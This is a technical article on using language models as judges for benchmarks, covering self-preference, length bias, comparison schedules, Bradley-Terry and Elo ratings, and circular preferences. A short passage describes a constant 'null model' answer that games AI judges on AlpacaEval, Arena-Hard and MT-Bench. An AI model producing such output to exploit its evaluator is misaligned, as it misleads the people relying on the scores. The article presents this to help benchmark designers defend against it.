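Additional evidence can show whether a correction is justified in a given case. One option is to write the same content in a short and a long version. Both versions have the same quality, so any consistent preference between them, after allowing for position, is length bias. The other option is to collect a few trusted verdicts and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. Xu and colleagues tried this rule 6,000 times, with ten trusted verdicts each time, and it never led them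 to apply the correction where length was a legitimate sign of quality. But the rule was cautious, and they applied the correction in only 34% of the cases where length was misleading.

### Answers from the judge's own family

A judge may also favour its own answers or those from other models in its family, such as Alibaba's Qwen models. A high win rate for that family doesn't prove this bias, since its answers may be the best.

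*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used judges and answers from four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). No judge rated its own answers, but each rated those of another model in its family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 62.0%, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%, so the Qwen judge's extra support was 7.6 points. Comparing the 62.0% with the average of 46.0% that the Qwen judge gave the other families would suggest a bias of 16 points, but part of that gap is there because the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly. The Yi judge's extra support for Yi's answers was also 7.6 points, since it gave them 49.7% and the other judges gave them 42.1%. Its 49.7% looks neutral on its own because Yi's answers were the weakest.

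Measured this way, all four judges favoured models from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points and 6.7 on average. The researchers compared this with the AlpacaEval top ten, where the median gap between neighbouring models was only 1.1 points.

Other studies find less self-preference. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a similar comparison and found that Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harder on its own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores and the other judges' average from each judge's scores, and found no significant preference in any of three families. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries. The size and direction of the bias seem to depend on the judge and the task.

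Hiding the models' names is not enough to remove self-preference. In a test on medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of this bias. Names alone can also bias scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) asked ten models to rate sets of story requirements, which carry no trace of writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

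Familiar wording is a likely reason why blind judges still favour their own family. In Awuni and colleagues' data, judges assigned each token of their own family's text roughly twice the probability they assigned to tokens of other text. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers that were about equally predictable to the judge and still found clear self-preference on coding tasks, but very little on health questions.

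A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer because it cannot solve the problem. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test that compares how often the judge accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts wrong answers from an equally capable model. Only the excess for its own answers counts as self-preference.

Self-preference can have a modest effect on a ranking. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo ranked five GPT models an average of 0.6 places higher than humans did and four Claude models one place lower. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models, and all three ranked them in the same order. Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large both ranked GPT-4 Turbo above themselves. However, those five models' scores were far apart, and a bias of a few points matters more when scores are close.

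### Constant answers

Correcting for length and style doesn't protect a benchmark against answers designed to exploit the judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant answer to every prompt, could get high scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Its length-controlled win rate was also high.

Judges have since become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs with objectively correct verdicts, Norman and colleagues measured 67% accuracy for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and 96% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. But a judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may still be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. A benchmark's designers can test for this by entering their own null model, which should finish last.

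## Comparing every pair of models

Even with an unbiased judge, ranking 20 models takes thousands of verdicts, and the benchmark's designers have to decide which models to compare on which prompts. That choice determines most of the cost and how much of the ranking comes from direct comparisons rather than inference.

### Three schedules

Twenty models make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. With 500 prompts and each pair of answers judged in both orders, a round-robin takes 190,000 verdicts. A baseline design, which compares each model only with an outside reference model, takes 20,000.

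A third option is a knockout tournament. *Arena-Lite* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2024) proposed running a separate one for each prompt. The models enter a random draw, the judge compares their answers two at a time, and the loser drops out until one answer remains. Each comparison eliminates one model and 19 have to go, so this takes 19 × 500 × 2 = 19,000 verdicts.

| Schedule | Verdicts | Comparisons per model | Prompts on which a given pair meets |
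|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 190,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Outside baseline | 20,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Knockout | 19,000 | 950 on average | 50 on average |

The round-robin gives a direct result for every pair, so it can show whether a model does unusually well against a particular opponent. In the baseline design, all 190 relations between the models must be inferred from each model's results against the baseline.

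In the knockout, every pair of models is likely to meet on some prompts, but not equally often. A model that loses its first match on a prompt is out for that prompt, while the eventual winner may play five matches. Strong models therefore meet each other more often than weak ones do, so there is more evidence for the order at the top of the ranking than at the bottom.

A knockout also needs a winner from every match, so if the two orders produce a tie, the designers need a tie-break such as a coin toss. The rounds must run one after another, whereas the other two schedules let the judge process all comparisons at once.

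### What a baseline cannot separate

If two models both beat the baseline on a prompt, or both lose to it, the result doesn't show which of them wrote the better answer. If the baseline's answer falls in the middle of the 20 models' answers, ten models win and ten lose, so the prompt separates 10 × 10 = 100 of the 190 pairs. If the baseline beats 18 of the 20, the prompt separates only 2 × 18 = 36 pairs.

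Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much this matters. They compared 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, a later version of the benchmark with 500 difficult questions and 250 creative writing requests. A full round-robin took 173,250 comparisons for each of five judges. They then used each model in turn as the baseline, at about 16,500 comparisons each, and checked how closely the resulting ranking matched the round-robin ranking.

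They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, with a τ of 0.957, or about 5 of the 231 pairs in the wrong order. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model of the group, with a τ of 0.818, or about 21 pairs. With GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, using o3 put about 39 pairs in the wrong order. o3 was a poor baseline because it beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts provided little information about the order of the rest.

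Arena-Hard's five-step verdicts recover some of this information because they distinguish a slight win over the baseline from a clear one. But with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and o3 as the baseline, two models got different verdicts only 45.5% of the time. With o3-mini, the most informative baseline, they got different verdicts 61.1% of the time.

These τ values measure agreement with the round-robin ranking, so a high τ shows only that a baseline reproduces the same judge's fuller results. The round-robin had almost no advantage in matching Arena's human ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, its τ was 0.495, compared with an average of 0.480 for the 22 baselines. The gap was even smaller for the other four judges, and for one of them the average baseline did slightly better. With 750 prompts, comparing every pair mainly protects against an unlucky choice of baseline.

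### The Bradley-Terry model

In a round-robin, average win rates are enough to rank the models, because every model meets the same opponents equally often. In a knockout, a model that often reaches the final meets stronger opponents, so its raw win rate understates how good it is. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by estimating all the models' strengths together. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry formalised the method in 1952.

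Each chatbot i gets a positive strength s_i, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined:

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Dividing the top and bottom by s_i, and writing each strength as s = exp(β), gives the usual form:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(β_j − β_i))

The β values are the Bradley-Terry ratings. The odds that model i beats model j, meaning its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, are exp(β_i − β_j), so adding rating differences multiplies the odds.

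Suppose A beats B on 60% of prompts and B beats C on 60%. Strengths of 9 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C fit these results, since 9/15 and 6/10 are both 60%. The predicted win rate of A over C is then 9/13, or 69.2%, even though A and C were never compared directly. Multiplying the odds gives the same result. A 60% win rate is odds of 1.5 to 1, so A's odds against C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, and 2.25 / 3.25 is 69.2%.

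Leaderboards usually show the ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. It stretches the β values so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points, so A is 70 points above B and 141 above C. A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% win rate. The top model on Arena in September 2026 led by two points, which corresponds to a 50.3% win rate.

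### Fitting the ratings

Real results rarely fit the formula exactly. Suppose the judge also compares A with C directly, on equally many prompts, and A wins 64% rather than the predicted 69.2%. No three ratings reproduce all three win rates. Maximum likelihood picks the ratings that make the observed verdicts as probable as possible, by maximising this sum over all pairs:

w_ij × ln P(i beats j) + w_ji × ln P(j beats i)

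Here w_ij is the number of times i beat j. In the best fit for the example, A is 57 points above B, and B is 57 points above C. The fitted win rates are 58.1% for both A over B and B over C, and 65.9% for A over C. Each differs from the observed rate by about two percentage points.

At the maximum of the likelihood, every model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Model A won 60% of prompts against one opponent and 64% against the other, and its fitted rates of 58.1% and 65.9% have the same sum, 124%. So in a complete round-robin, Bradley-Terry ratings rank the models in the same order as their average win rates. The ratings add a scale and predictions for individual pairs. The order is also the same in a baseline design, where a higher win rate against the reference always means a higher rating.

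Win rate and Bradley-Terry can rank models in different orders when comparisons are spread unevenly across models. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on human votes. The correlation between their rankings was 0.98 in a controlled collection, where each of 11 models had between 501 and 529 comparisons, and 0.91 on Arena data, where the number per model ranged from 954 to 30,416.

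The formula is a strong simplification. It has to describe the 190 win rates among 20 models with just 19 free values, because adding the same number to every rating leaves the predictions unchanged. No set of ratings can represent a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Why Arena dropped Elo updates

Arena kept the Elo scale but abandoned Elo's method for calculating ratings. In chess, each game changes both players' ratings by a constant K times the difference between the actual and expected result. With K = 32, if two players have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. Recent games count more than old ones, which makes sense for players whose ability changes.

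LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the order of the votes should not matter, because most chatbots do not change and the site has the whole record. Fitting all the votes at once with Bradley-Terry gave more stable ratings. Because the method assumes that each model's strength is fixed, LMSYS also began to rate two versions of GPT-4 separately instead of as one model. The March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which corresponds to a 57% win rate for the March version. LMSYS cautioned that a change in the site's users or prompts could explain part of the gap.

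Elo did predict unseen Arena results better than Bradley-Terry in Daynauth and colleagues' test, scoring 0.90 against 0.82 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. Bradley-Terry overrated some models with lopsided records. The researchers still advise against Elo because its rankings depended heavily on K and remained unstable even after averaging over 1,000 random orders of the games. The difference in accuracy matters little for an LLM judge working through a balanced schedule, since all the methods they tested were about equally accurate on the controlled data.

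Arena still uses Bradley-Terry. According to LMArena's *arena rank*, its current software also reweights the data so that models with few votes are treated fairly, and calculates confidence intervals from a formula instead of by bootstrapping.

### Ties and soft verdicts

The basic formula doesn't account for ties. LMSYS counts each tie as half a win and half a loss, so a model that wins 30% of prompts, loses 10% and ties on the rest gets the same 70-point lead as one that wins 60% and loses 40%. Fang and colleagues list extensions, such as the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, that give ties their own probability.

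The fit can also replace each win or loss with the judge's probability that an answer is better. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) attaches this probability to every comparison, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) calls the resulting method soft Bradley-Terry. If the judge gives A's answer a 65% chance of being better, the comparison counts as 0.65 of a win for A and 0.35 of a win for B.

The designers should first average the judge's probabilities over both orders, since otherwise its position bias would end up in the ratings.

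Soft and hard ratings can differ greatly. If the judge gives A a 65% chance of beating B on every prompt, the soft fit puts A about 108 points ahead. If the designers instead record a win whenever the probability exceeds one half, A wins every prompt and its lead in the hard fit has no limit.

### Connected comparisons

Placing models on a common scale requires a chain of comparisons between any two of them. Suppose a benchmark compares ten coding models with one another and ten writing models with one another, but never a coding model with a writing model. Adding 100 points to every coding model's rating would not change the prediction for any pair that was compared, so we cannot tell from the verdicts which group is stronger. Comparing one coding model with one writing model would connect the groups, but the gap between them would then depend entirely on that comparison. In a baseline design,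 every chain runs through the reference model, while a knockout with random draws soon connects the models through many chains.

Connection alone doesn't guarantee usable ratings. If one model wins every comparison, raising its rating always makes the observed results more probable, so the best-fitting rating is infinite. Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 proof that the ratings are finite and unique only if, however one splits the models into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. A tie between the groups also counts, since it gives each side half a win.

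The standard remedy is regularisation, a penalty on extreme ratings. It gives the unbeaten model a finite rating and keeps it in first place, but the size of its lead depends on how strong a penalty the designers chose.

### How Arena-Lite performed

Son and colleagues' knockout method, first released in 2024 and published in 2025, draws a new random bracket for each prompt and fits Bradley-Terry ratings to all the results. The number of places in a bracket must be a power of two, so 20 models go into a bracket of 32, and the 12 empty places let some models skip a round.

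The first test of the knockout schedule was a simulation. It used real Arena ratings as the truth, generated random match results for judges of varying accuracy, and measured how well each schedule recovered the true order. The knockout did better than the baseline design across different numbers of models, numbers of prompts and levels of judge accuracy.

The simulation favours the method because it draws every result from the Bradley-Terry formula. In a real knockout, a weak model reaches the final mainly on prompts where it happened to write an unusually good answer, so its results in late rounds may make it look stronger than it is. The formula for judge accuracy is also odd, because it multiplies the win probability by the accuracy. With an accuracy of 0.8, two equal models would each have a 40% chance of beating the other, which leaves 20% of matches unaccounted for.

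The second test used real answers from 19 leading models to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts. The judge saw each pair of answers, which alternated in order between prompts, once and had to pick a winner. The baseline was GPT-4-0314. The table shows the median Spearman correlation with Arena's human ranking over 500 trials, where 1 means the same order.

| Judge | Schedule | 50 prompts | 100 | 250 | 500 |
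|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 0.895 | 0.935 | 0.963 | 0.964 |
| GPT-4o | Knockout | 0.905 | 0.940 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Baseline | 0.895 | 0.908 | 0.917 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Knockout | 0.901 | 0.919 | 0.931 | 0.933 |

The knockout ranked models slightly better than the baseline design in most settings. With GPT-4o as the judge and 500 prompts, its advantage was 0.006, equivalent to about three or four swaps of neighbouring models in the ranking. With 250 prompts, the baseline design was slightly ahead. The knockout's advantage was larger for weaker judges, at 0.055 for Qwen2.5 7B. It did worse than the baseline design with two very small judges, but neither design gave a good ranking with them.

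The choice of baseline may account for some of the difference. GPT-4-0314 was probably weaker than most of the 19 models, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that both weak and very strong baselines produce poorer rankings. A mid-ranked baseline might have eliminated the difference.

Knockouts are also awkward for a leaderboard that keeps growing, because a new model has no place in the old brackets. Son and colleagues tried a binary search, which compares the new model with one in the middle of the ranking and then moves up or down. With GPT-4o as the judge, this put models an average of 1.7 places from their correct rank. Comparing the new model with the top model on all prompts was more accurate, with an average error of 1.4 places.

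### When to pay for the full round-robin

For n models, a round-robin takes (n − 1)/2 times as many comparisons as comparing each model with an outside baseline. With three models the number is the same, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs in that case. With five models a round-robin takes twice as many comparisons, and with 20 it takes 9.5 times as many.

A round-robin makes more sense when good prompts are scarce. On 50 prompts, 20 models need 190 × 50 × 2 = 19,000 verdicts, slightly fewer than a baseline design needs on 500 prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues drew random subsets of 50 to 750 prompts and compared the resulting rankings with Arena's. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the round-robin's average correlation with Arena hardly depended on the number of prompts, while the baseline rankings needed about 600 prompts to catch up. With the smallest judge, Qwen3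 8B, the baseline rankings overtook the round-robin at around 150 prompts.

Fifty prompts still cover fewer tasks than 500, and the round-robin's results varied more from one small subset to another. The 190 comparisons on one prompt also share that prompt's peculiarities, so they are not independent.

Often only part of the ranking needs this much detail. A developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should compare those two directly and can ignore the other 189 pairs. For a leaderboard, the designers could rank all 20 models against a mid-ranked baseline, then run a round-robin among the top five. The round-robin adds 10 × 500 × 2 = 10,000 verdicts, bringing the total to 30,000, and gives direct comparisons for the ranks readers look at most.

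Comparing every pair is most useful when the designers doubt that a single scale fits their judge's preferences. A baseline design doesn't compare the ranked models directly, so it cannot show whether the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With 20 models, a round-robin can check all 1,140 groups of three for such cycles.

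## Circular preferences and repeated prompts

A Bradley-Terry rating gives each model a single number, which only makes sense if the judge's preferences are transitive. The rating also gives every prompt the same weight, so a benchmark with many similar prompts favours the models that do well on them.

### Hard cycles and soft violations

Preferences are transitive if a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In a hard cycle, the judge prefers C to A instead. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts contradictions involving ties as failures of transitivity, such as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Such a result is weaker evidence against a judge than a hard cycle, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

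In a soft violation, the order of the models is consistent but the win rates don't fit a single scale. Suppose A beats B on 52% of prompts, B beats C on 72%, and A beats C on 70%. There is no cycle, but on a single scale the first two results imply that A beats C on 73.6% of prompts, not 70%. Such a mismatch can change a ranking. In a baseline design with C as the reference model, B ranks first with 72%, even though A beats B in the direct comparison.

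Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured both kinds of violation. For soft violations, they took three models, used the Bradley-Terry formula to predict each pair's win rate from those of the other two pairs, and averaged the distance between the predicted and observed win rates. Suppose a judge prefers A to B and B to C. Unlike a count of cycles, this measure distinguishes a judge that then gives A a 49% chance against C from one that gives it no chance.

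### Cycles on single prompts

The researchers first tested GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges on four groups of three models, using AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Each judge saw every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the four probabilities. They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. They repeated the count without this tie band, so any average above 50% was a win and only hard cycles remained. The table shows the share of prompts with a violation.

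| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo, with ties | GPT-4 Turbo, hard cycles | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, hard cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4-0314 | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

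With ties, GPT-4 Turbo violated transitivity on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 21% to 23%. Hard cycles were much rarer, at no more than 2.9% for either judge. A judge that picked each winner by coin flip would produce hard cycles on 25% of prompts, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are circular.

Some of the violations with ties are consistent with a single rating scale. If a judge gives A a 52% chance of beating B, and B a 52% chance of beating C, a single scale implies a 54% chance that A beats C. The first two results count as ties and the third as a win, so the prompt counts as a violation even though the ratings fit perfectly.

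GPT-3.5 Turbo's low rate of hard cycles doesn't make it a good judge. On more than 96% of prompts, at least one of its three preferences changed when the answers swapped places. After averaging, its preferences were mostly close to 50%, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the remaining differences came from other fixed biases, such as length. Such a bias needn't cause cycles, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce one.

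Position bias also accounts for most of GPT-4 Turbo's violations. In the last group in the table, where the three models are closest in strength, all three preferences stayed the same when the answers swapped positions on 217 prompts, and only one of those prompts had a violation. The other 588 prompts had 67 violations. Using both orders instead of one random order reduced GPT-4 Turbo's violations by 17% to 44%, depending on the group.

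Asking GPT-4 Turbo to reason before its verdict on the same three models raised the number of prompts with three stable preferences from 217 to 301, but it also raised violations from 68 to 153 and hard cycles from 23 to 47. One possible reason for the added violations and cycles is that reasoning makes each verdict nearly certain. When the verdicts from the two orders conflict, their average then falls very close to 50%, and tiny differences decide which answer counts as the winner.

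### From prompts to whole models

Xu and colleagues ran a full round-robin of 20 models with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and looked for cycles in the overall win rates. They found no hard cycles when they averaged four verdicts per prompt, but one appeared when they kept only one randomly chosen verdict per prompt. In that cycle, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. A cycle between whole models can therefore come from noisy verdicts.

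Soft violations remained even in the averaged results. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, so they should have had the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus. But GPT-4o won 68% and GPT-4 Turbo won 72%, a difference of about 33 points on the Elo scale.

The researchers also used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, which produced 20 rankings. Only four models had the same rank in all of them. On average, 61% of models kept their rank between any two rankings. Counting unchanged ranks is a strict test, because a single swap of neighbours changes two ranks. Even a perfectly transitive judge would produce some swaps by chance, because each win rate comes from a limited number of prompts.

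Bradley-Terry ratings from the round-robin matched Arena's human ranking slightly better than AlpacaEval's baseline ranking did. With length control, the Spearman correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4% and Kendall's τ from 82.1% to 86.3%, and the round-robin reversed 13 of Arena's 190 pairs, compared with the baseline's 17. Length control made a much larger difference, reducing the baseline's reversed pairs from 35 to 17. The round-robin also used many more verdicts, so part of its small gain may come from less noise rather than better handling of soft violations.

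### The SWIM tournament

To avoid the cost of a full round-robin, Xu and colleagues propose Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM). It borrows from Swiss-system tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar scores. A new model enters the ranking as follows:

1. The judge compares it with a randomly chosen ranked model on every prompt.
2. A Bradley-Terry fit gives it a provisional rating.
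3. The judge compares it with the closest-rated model it has not yet met, and the program fits the ratings again.
4. Step 3 repeats until the number of opponents reaches the base-2 logarithm of the number of ranked models, rounded up.

A 21st model is therefore compared with 5 models instead of 20. Ranking 20 models from scratch takes 65 pairings instead of 190. In tests without length control, SWIM's ranking agreed with Arena's about as well as the round-robin ranking did, and both agreed with it better than AlpacaEval's baseline ranking.

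SWIM is a poor way to look for cycles, however, because it covers only 65 of the 190 pairings, so most groups of three models lack at least one comparison.

### Counting circular triads

A group of three with a hard cycle is called a circular triad. If every pair has a winner, we can count these triads from the number of wins alone. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula from Kendall and Smith's work on the reliability of judges:

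T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of s_i(s_i − 1)/2 over all models

Here n is the number of models and s_i is the number of opponents that model i beats. The first term counts all groups of three models. The second term counts the groups without a cycle, since each of these has exactly one model that beats both others. The difference is the number of circular triads. For example, if four models have 3, 1, 1 and 1 wins, there are four groups, and the top model beats both others in three of them. The remaining group, made up of the three models with one win each, is circular.

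For an even number of models n, the largest possible number of circular triads is n(n² − 4)/24. With 20 models, at most 330 of the 1,140 groups of three can be circular. Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency is 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of circular triads and T_max is the largest possible number. It is 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are as many as possible. If a coin flip decided each comparison, 285 triads would be circular on average, for a coefficient of about 0.14.

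The coefficient needs no human labels, but it doesn't show whether a judge would give the same ranking again. A judge that made up a new random order on every run would score a perfect 1 each time. Pokharel and colleagues had three small models prioritise people for housing or emergency care in four sets of real cases. On all four sets, Llama 3 8B was the most transitive, but Qwen2.5 7B gave the most repeatable rankings.

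### Noise between similar answers

Many cycles probably come from judge error, because a judge that can barely tell three answers apart will sometimes order them in a circle by chance. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are common when the answers are nearly equal, and GPT-4 Turbo's results on AlpacaEval fit this pattern.

Zarei and colleagues looked for cycles in 800 groups of three summaries, keeping only the groups in which all three preferences stayed the same when each pair was shown in the opposite order. At most 1.7% of the remaining groups were circular, and half of the combinations of judge and prompt layout had no cycles. In the worst case, though, only 117 groups remained. Finding no cycles in 117 groups is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%.

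*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports more contradictions. Judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions, which makes 15 pairs and 30 verdicts per question. The researchers calculated the fewest verdicts they would have to change to get a consistent order, with ties allowed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this number was 1.1 when the answers came from models of very different ability and 4.1 when they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. For GPT-5-Chat, the corresponding numbers were 2.2 and 6.7.

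Nearly all of these changes only reconcile verdicts from the two orders of presentation. On the similar answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting verdicts on 25% of pairs, or 3.75 per question, and each conflict requires at least one change. That leaves about 0.3 changes per question for all other contradictions combined. Human annotators needed 6.5 changes on a sample of the same set, about 5 of them because of conflicts between the two orders. Different people judged each order, so the human figure includes disagreement between annotators.

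The number of contradictions is also a weak guide to a ranking's quality. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six judges rank 200 school texts by readability and 200 student essays by quality. When conflicting verdicts were counted as ties, every judge had hard cycles in 0.0% of groups. The rate of contradictions in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie, ranged from 3.6% to 29.3%. On the essays, this rate was 29.3% for Gemma 3 4B and 10.7% for GPT-5.4 nano, but their rankings correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.67 and 0.68).

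Consistency on pairs that people had rated far apart predicted ranking accuracy much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across the twelve combinations of judge and text collection. Mistakes on clearly different texts can distort the whole order, whereas reversing a close pair moves at most two neighbouring texts.

### Using cycles to select data

If most cycles are errors, leaving out the prompts with the most cycles might improve a ranking. Huang, Sun and Yang tested this on MT-Bench in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (June 2026). They added four paraphrases of each of the 80 questions, which gave 400 prompts. Two judges, GPT-5 and the open model M-Prometheus-14B, compared all 190 pairs of 20 models on every prompt, for 76,000 comparisons per judge.

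For each prompt, the researchers counted cycles of three and four models, including cycles with some ties. In each of MT-Bench's eight categories, they kept the 25 of 50 prompts with the fewest cycles. They then fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to repeated samples of 20 of these prompts and compared the resulting rankings with Arena's.

Filtering raised the average Spearman correlation with Arena from 0.864 to 0.888 with GPT-5 as judge, and from 0.834 to 0.860 with M-Prometheus. The effect varied by category. With GPT-5, the correlation rose from 0.80 to 0.90 on extraction questions but fell from 0.91 to 0.88 on humanities questions.

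The filter may work partly by changing which questions are used rather than by removing errors. Cycles are rare when answers differ clearly in quality, so a low count can mean that the prompt separates the models well. When Huang and colleagues kept at most two versions of each question, GPT-5's average correlation was 0.860, slightly below the unfiltered result, and the improvement for M-Prometheus shrank to about half. This limit also left less data, so the comparison is inconclusive.

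Huang and colleagues also analyse a simplified case in which every comparison has the same chance of being right. In this case, using only prompts with no circular triads roughly halves the number needed to recover the true order. But for 20 models and a judge that is right 70% of the time, such prompts would almost never occur. Removing prompts with cycles also can't correct a stable bias, which can produce a transitive but wrong ranking.

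### When a cycle is real

A cycle can also reflect real differences in what the models do well. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of coding, writing and maths prompts, and the judge always identifies the better answer.

| Prompts | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Writing | B | C | A |
| Maths | C | A | B |

Model A beats model B on coding and maths, B beats C on coding and writing, and C beats A on writing and maths. Each winner has an overall win rate of 67% in its pair, so the three models form a hard cycle even though the judge is transitive on every prompt. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Separate ratings for each category would describe the models much better.

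A cycle on a single prompt can have a similar cause. If the rows of the table were accuracy, completeness and clarity, a judge that chose the answer that was better on more criteria would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Judges may also change their criteria from one pair to the next. Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair, which reduced the number of changes needed for a consistent order by 11%. A rubric rules out cycles only if it gives each answer a fixed score, such as a weighted sum of the criteria.

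The designers can test whether a cycle between models is real by collecting fresh prompts from the same categories and judging every pair in both orders. A cycle caused by noise should usually disappear, while one caused by the models' different strengths should return and show up in the results by category. A stable judge bias could also make a cycle return, so human verdicts on some of the prompts would still be useful.

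A real cycle can disappear when the mix of prompts changes. If the benchmark in the example had twice as many coding prompts, A would beat B on 75% of prompts, B would beat C on 75%, and A and C would split the prompts evenly. A would then rank first.

### How repeated prompts change a rating

Suppose model A loses to model B on all 20 spreadsheet prompts in a 100-prompt benchmark, but wins 60 of the other 80. Its win rate is 60%, which puts it 70 Elo points ahead. The designers then add two copies of every spreadsheet prompt. A still wins 60 prompts, but out of 140, so its win rate falls to 43% and it is now 50 points behind. If the designers treat the copies as independent prompts, the confidence interval also narrows, even though the copies contain no new information.

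Repeating similar prompts is sometimes justified. If a third or more of users' requests concern spreadsheets, an average meant to represent those users should give spreadsheets that much weight. Repetition is a problem when it is accidental or when someone adds prompts to hurt a competitor.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts with 17 models. They added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 extra prompts, its Elo rank had already dropped sharply from first place. Under the researchers' equilibrium ratings method, it stayed first even with 500 extra prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so self-preference may partly explain its first place, but the test concerns how the ranking changed as prompts were added.

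The researchers also simulated developers who repeatedly release whichever model gets the highest rating. With Elo ratings, the models increasingly specialised in the skills most common in the initial prompts. Adding the prompts that best separated the existing models made this worse. With equilibrium ratings, the models improved across a wider range of skills.

### Equilibrium ratings

An equilibrium rating doesn't average over all prompts equally. Liu and colleagues set up a game with three players, whose choices determine the weights:

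- The "king" chooses a model and gains when the judge prefers its answer to the rebel's.
- The "rebel" chooses an opposing model and gains when the king loses. It pays a penalty for choosing the same model as the king.
- The prompt player chooses a prompt and gains more when the judge has a stronger preference between the two answers, whichever one wins.

Each player can choose at random with fixed probabilities. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own probabilities. A model's rating is how much the king's expected payoff would change if the king switched to that model while the other two players kept their strategies. Models that the king already uses in equilibrium have a rating of zero, and worse choices have negative ratings.

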